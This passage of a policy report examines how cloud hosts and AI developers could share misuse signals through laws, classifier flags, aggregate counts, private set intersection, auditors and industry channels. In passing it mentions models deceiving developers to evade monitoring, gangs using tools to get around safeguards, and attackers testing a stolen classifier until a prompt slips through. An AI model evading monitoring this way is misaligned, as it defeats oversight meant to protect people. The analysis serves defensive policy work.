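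## Laws and technical arrangements that could restore visibility

The new AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require a cloud company to tell a developer that someone is misusing its model, and neither does the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models. They make developers report serious incidents, but only the ones they know about. Hosts could tell developers much more without handing over customers' text. Developers could start by publishing how much of their models' use they can monitor.

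### Who has to report what

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving one of its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

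Very little misuse would meet the definition of a critical safety incident. The part of the definition most relevant to customers' misuse covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft with "no meaningful human oversight".

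The GTG-1002 hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, but people still directed parts of the campaign, and as far as is publicly known, it caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report it under this law.

The definition can also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. When a host runs the service, the monitoring may belong to the host, so the definition might not cover a model that deceived only the host.

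The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 with almost the same definitions but a shorter deadline. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also sets a 72-hour deadline based on reasonable belief. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on the same day as New York's.

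None of these laws requires a company to report incidents just because it hosts a model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts or licenses other companies' models isn't a frontier developer. A host that also trains large models can be one, and Google presumably is because of Gemini. But a developer has to report incidents involving "its" frontier models, so Google probably wouldn't have to report misuse of Claude on Google Cloud.

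The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, as the European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code, gives developers of these general-purpose models a way to comply. Its definition of a serious incident covers much smaller incidents than the American definitions do. A single death can count, as can a serious cybersecurity breach or serious harm to someone's health or property.

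Companies that sign the code must also help third parties report incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels. These third parties include users and "downstream providers", which are companies that build AI systems on a developer's model. A developer would therefore have to tell a host where to send a report, but the code doesn't oblige the host to send one.

| Law or code | Who reports | What counts | When the clock starts | Deadline | Must a host tell the developer? |
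|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Mostly catastrophic harm, loss of control or theft of a model that injures someone, and some deception by models | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Same | Developer determines, or reasonably believes, that it occurred | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer | Same | Developer reasonably believes that it occurred | 72 hours | No |
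| EU code, safety chapter | Developers that sign it | Serious harm to people, property, rights, infrastructure or cybersecurity | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |

### An attack on a power company

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a host discovers that thieves with a customer's stolen key have been using a hosted model to break into power companies in Europe and the United States. The model is large enough for all four sets of rules to apply. Its developer has signed the EU code but has no logs of the attack.

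If the attack did $40 million of damage and hurt nobody, the developer wouldn't have to report it in any of the three states, even if it knew everything. Under the EU code, it would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

Suppose the attack did $2 billion of damage and the model carried it out with no meaningful human oversight. The states' rules would apply too, but only once the developer knew. If the host told the developer everything on 20 March, the developer would have to report by 23 March in New York and Illinois, 25 March in the EU and 4 April in California. The EU deadline would be 22 March if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the power supply.

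If the host kept quiet, none of those deadlines would start. The developer might still learn of the attack from the news, and the EU code requires signatories to follow police and media reports. But a news story about a blackout is unlikely to name the model the hackers used.

The host could report the attack to the states itself, because all three let members of the public submit incidents. Officials must review developers' reports, but they can choose whether to read anyone else's. Officials may share reports with other parts of government, but these laws don't provide for sharing them with the developer.

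Even a developer that learned of the attack would struggle to write a good report. Under the EU code, the report should cover the chain of events, the inputs used and any safeguards that failed, most of which only the host would know. The developer can record in its first report that some of this is missing, but the final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, is supposed to cover it all. The code's preamble warns that such information is often scattered or lost before a developer hears of an incident, and encourages agreements with licensees to share it. An agreement signed after the attack would be too late if the host never stored the model's traffic.

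These rules give a developer some reason to prefer not to know about incidents, because learning of one creates a duty to report it. The EU code is meant to reduce the fear of reporting by stating that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to Europe's data-breach rules, under which reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but cautions that it's not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

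California and New York also require large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework that describes how they identify critical incidents. Illinois will require this from 2028. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a promise in it to obtain misuse reports from hosts would be enforceable. A developer could avoid this by writing a vaguer framework.

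### Flags from the developer's classifiers

The most direct technical remedy is for the host to run the developer's misuse classifiers on each request and answer as it processes them, and send the developer only the results. If a score crosses a threshold set by the developer, the host keeps the text on its own systems and sends a short record containing the type of harm, its severity, the date and a random case number. The developer can quote the case number when it asks the host to review the text or suspend the account.

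This gives the developer a little content visibility, since it learns that someone probably asked for help with hacking but not what they asked. It gives no identity visibility. If the host adds a code that stays the same for each account, the developer also gets some linkage. Without knowing any names, it could tell whether forty flags came from one account or from forty different accounts, which would suggest different things.

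The records would still reveal something about customers. If a developer knew that a host had only one large pharmaceutical customer, it could easily attribute a run of biology flags to that customer. Changing the account codes every month would make it harder to build a profile of a customer, but it would also hide an attacker who worked slowly over several months.

Because misuse is rare, most of a classifier's flags would be false alarms. The host would also need to send its reviewers' verdicts, or the developer couldn't tell whether a large number of flags came from widespread misuse or a badly tuned classifier. Those reviewers would have to read the flagged text, which some customers' contracts now forbid.

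The classifier could also be outdated or switched off without the developer noticing, as happened for eleven months on Anthropic's own feedback platforms. To check, a developer could open an ordinary account with the host and send harmless test messages that the classifier should flag. If no flags came back, something would be wrong. Developers would be foolish to rely on a host's flags without this inexpensive check.

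### Monthly totals, and what Clio shows about them

A host could instead send only monthly totals. It would run a classifier, count the flagged accounts in each category and send those counts with the total number of accounts. The developer could see whether suspected misuse was more common on the host's service than on its own, but it couldn't read the content of any individual case, identify the user or link it to other cases.

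Totals can reveal information about individual customers. If a hospital is the only new customer in April and the count of biology flags rises from 60 to 95, the developer can guess who caused the rise. The standard defence, differential privacy, adds random noise so that one account's presence makes little difference to the published figure. A fairly strict version would typically shift each count by about 14. That hardly matters for a count of 400 flagged accounts, but it would make a count of three meaningless, even though those three accounts might be the most important.

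Anthropic already has a more elaborate way of summarising its own traffic. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that lets analysts study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few conversations or users. A model then checks each group's summary for private information, scoring it from 1 (direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (only general details).

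A host could run something similar and share the summaries. A developer would learn more from them than from a count of flags because they could reveal types of use that nobody had built a classifier for. But the host would have to keep the descriptions long enough to group them, which conflicts with promises to store nothing.

Clio removes small groups of chats from its results to make people harder to identify, but this also makes rare misuse harder to find. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper on extracting private information from this kind of summary, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group small enough to remove. At that threshold, twelve chats about making a virus more contagious would disappear from the results unless the software put them in a larger group with ordinary virology chats.

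The privacy protection is also imperfect. Anthropic acknowledged in *Clio* that personal details might survive several stages, especially if the stages fail in related ways. For example, a model that doesn't recognise an unusual name as a name could miss it both when writing a description and when checking the summary. Anthropic also warned that summaries could expose sensitive facts about a community without identifying any one person. It says it audits the protections regularly.

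Customers could also exploit the minimum group size. If the limit were 50, someone who wanted to expose one person's conversation could write 49 similar ones from several accounts to bring the group up to the minimum. A host that shared summaries would therefore need to guard against deliberate manipulation by customers as well as accidental leaks.

### Matching accounts without exchanging lists

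A developer and a host could also check whether the same people have used both services. For example, a developer that has banned 2,000 accounts might want to know whether any of their owners are among the host's customers. Neither company should have to show the other its list.

One simple approach is for both companies to scramble their email addresses with the same public formula, called a hash, and compare the results. This offers little protection, because anyone who receives the scrambled list can run millions of known addresses through the formula and look for matches.

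A better method, private set intersection, uses secret numbers. Both companies first turn each email address into a number, *h*. The developer has a secret number *a* and the host has a secret number *b*, and they do all the arithmetic modulo a large prime, meaning that they keep only the remainder after dividing by it. The exchange works like this:

1. The host computes *h*ᵇ for each of its customers and sends the results to the developer.
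2. The developer raises each result to the power *a* and returns them in the same order.
3. The developer also sends *h*ᵃ for each account it has banned, and the host raises these to the power *b*.
4. The host compares the two lists. Because (*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ, the same address gives the same number on both.

The host learns which of its customers the developer has banned and can look at those accounts more closely. If the host reports back, the developer gains linkage and learns who matched, but still sees none of their requests. If both companies follow the procedure, neither learns the other's unmatched addresses.

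The method fails when people change their details. A banned user can easily open a new email account, so payment cards and phone numbers would be more useful for matching than email addresses. Someone using a stolen key appears under the victim's name, so the method would either miss the thief or cast suspicion on the victim. Innocent employees can also share a company card with a banned colleague. A match is therefore a reason to review an account, but closing the account on that basis alone would be unfair.

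### An auditor inside the host's systems

The last option is for an independent auditor to read a random sample of the host's records. The host would give the auditor a complete list of accounts, including exempt ones, and the auditor would choose the sample. The auditor would read the sampled text on the host's systems, publish a misuse rate and report serious cases to the host.

The auditor could see content and customers' identities, and could link activity within that host's service. The developer would get only an estimate, plus whatever the agreement lets the auditor pass on. A stranger would read a few customers' text, but no text would leave the host.

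Under many current terms, hosts keep text for at most 30 days, so an auditor who came once a year could read only about 8 per cent of the year's traffic. A customer who knew the date could behave well for the month before it. The auditor would therefore need to sample traffic every month, and where nobody stores a model's traffic, the host would have to start keeping some of it. Even then, a random sample would probably miss a single group of attackers.

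Illinois has adopted some of the necessary rules for a different kind of audit. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the state law's requirements on frameworks and transparency. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer and must get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict note-taking.

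The Illinois auditor could ask a developer for evidence that its hosts run the safeguards described in its framework. But the law doesn't require the hosts to share their logs, so the auditor might learn only that the developer doesn't know whether the safeguards are running.

| Option | Visibility the developer gains | What it reveals about customers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host returns classifier flags | Type of content; linkage if accounts have stable codes | That an unnamed customer triggered a flag | False alarms, or a classifier that isn't running |
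| Host sends totals | None for individual cases; an overall rate | Little, unless a total changes because of one customer | Rare misuse disappears |
| Companies match accounts | Linkage and identity, for matches only | That a customer also had a banned account elsewhere | New or stolen identities |
| Auditor samples records | None directly; an estimate of misuse | Full text of a few accounts, to the auditor only | Needs stored text and misses rare cases |

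In the power-company example, flags would have given the developer the best chance of learning about the attack while it was happening. The host's monthly totals might have risen slightly. Matching would have found nothing unless the thieves had reused their own details, and an auditor's sample would have been very unlikely to include the attack. If developers and hosts adopt only one of these options to catch attackers, they should choose flags. An auditor's sample would be more useful for estimating how common misuse is.

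### A channel that already exists

Some of the companies that would need to cooperate already have an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They include the three big cloud hosts and the main developers whose models those hosts run.

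The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The sharing is voluntary, and the members' experts and lawyers helped set its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, as well as threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

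Much ordinary misuse seems to fall outside these categories. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. Microsoft's Storm-2139 case would fit, because the group used stolen keys and tools for getting around safeguards. The case of the Kenyan operator who had Claude write political tweets probably wouldn't, since they may simply have had an account and asked. OpenAI still told Anthropic about suspicious activity in that case, so companies evidently share some information whether or not the agreement covers it.

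The Forum reports that members have exchanged information, including collections of jailbreaks. A developer that can't see a host's traffic can still use these to train its next model to resist jailbreaks first used elsewhere. But the Forum's public descriptions don't give the number of warnings that hosts sent to developers or the share that led to a ban. There is good evidence that members use the channel, but hardly any on whether it fills the gap in monitoring.

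In slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, the Frontier Model Forum described incident reporting as typically one-way, from industry to an authority, after an incident. The state laws fit that description well. But a developer trying to stop an attack needs the host to warn it sooner.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued in May for clearer legal frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing. The request seems reasonable for narrow exchanges like these, although companies have an obvious interest in legal protection. A host's lawyers may well tell it to stay silent if they aren't sure it can lawfully warn a competitor about a customer.

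### Checking who the customers are

Another proposal is to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, roughly as banks do. None of the three state laws requires hosts to do this. The EU code covers developers, though it mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard.

Verification would help the host identify its customers, but the developer would benefit only if the host shared what it learned. Anthropic can already ask Bedrock customers who they are and how they use its models, and with a flag from AWS it would know whom to ask.

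Identity checks would make it harder to open dozens of accounts under false names, but they would do little about stolen keys or the customers of a verified reseller. Strict checks might exclude honest people in poorer countries who lack the right documents, while organised criminals could get through by paying someone to register a company. Verification would be useful alongside monitoring but a poor replacement for it.

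### Objections from customers, competitors and security teams

Some customers who objected to data sharing on Bedrock in June 2026 would probably object to flags too. A law firm whose client faces hacking charges could set off dozens of flags while doing proper legal work, and an outsider can learn something about the case even from a flag without text.

The complaints in June were about sending Anthropic every prompt and answer. A flag contains far less, and the host could withhold it until its own staff had confirmed serious misuse. But this wouldn't work for customers whose contracts let no outsider read the text. They would have to review their own flags, as Anthropic plans for its new enterprise system, or the developer would have to list them as unmonitored.

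Sharing can also hurt competition. Amazon and Google sell their own models alongside other developers' models. A developer that received detailed records could learn which of a host's customers were growing fastest and offer them a direct deal. An agreement among rivals to refuse the same customers might also break competition law. Companies could reduce these risks by sending flags only to safety staff and leaving out sales figures. Each company should also decide for itself what to do about an account.

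That last rule also matters for fairness. Anthropic has reversed some of its bans on appeal. If every host had copied those bans, an innocent business could have lost access to AI models across the industry because of one company's mistake, with no obvious place to appeal.

Security teams may worry about giving hosts a copy of the classifier, because an attacker who stole it could test prompts against it in private until one got through. This danger is real, but a host that runs the service already holds the model itself, which is a much more valuable target. The flags create a smaller risk. A record of which attacks went unnoticed would help criminals, so the companies should delete old records and avoid putting dangerous text in them.

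### What developers should publish

Some of this will take years to negotiate, but a developer could publish much sooner how much of each channel its monitoring covers, what use it leaves out, and which flags the developer received from hosts. It should do so at least twice a year, and whenever it cites a low number of misuse cases as evidence of safety.

A filled-in version might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

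| Channel | Share of known use, in tokens | Portion the developer's own checks cover | Flags received from host | Accounts the host confirmed as misusing the model | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own services | 55% | 95% | Does not apply | Does not apply | A feedback platform with no classifier |
| Developer-run services sold by clouds | 10% | 100% | Does not apply | Does not apply | None |
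| Host A | 25% | 0% | 1,200 | 60 | Customers exempt from storage |
| Host B | 10% | 0% | No agreement | Unknown | All traffic |
| Isolated government deployments | Unknown | 0% | No agreement | Unknown | All traffic |

The developer's overall coverage here is 62 per cent of known use (0.55 × 95% + 0.10 × 100%). The entry for Host B is "no agreement" instead of zero, because a reader might take zero to mean that the host looked and found nothing. The developer should also state how much of the covered text it deletes immediately, since investigators can't reread deleted text.

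A careful criminal can already find out much of what the table would show, because cloud companies' public terms reveal which models' traffic nobody stores. Developers may still object that criminals would read the table and move to Host B. If that risk seemed too high, a developer could combine its hosts into one row and give the details to regulators.

Developers could report these figures under several existing rules. California and New York require large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their safety frameworks, and Illinois will too from 2028. A developer that weakened a safeguard because it had seen little misuse could include its coverage in that justification, so that readers could judge how thoroughly it had looked for misuse. The EU code requires developers to tell regulators how people have used a model and what the limits of its safeguards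 are.

New York could go further without a new law. Under the RAISE Act, its new AI office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, so it could ask developers for coverage figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will operate in all of them. If so, a New York rule could influence what developers publish everywhere. But the Trump administration has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome, and New York's could be among them.
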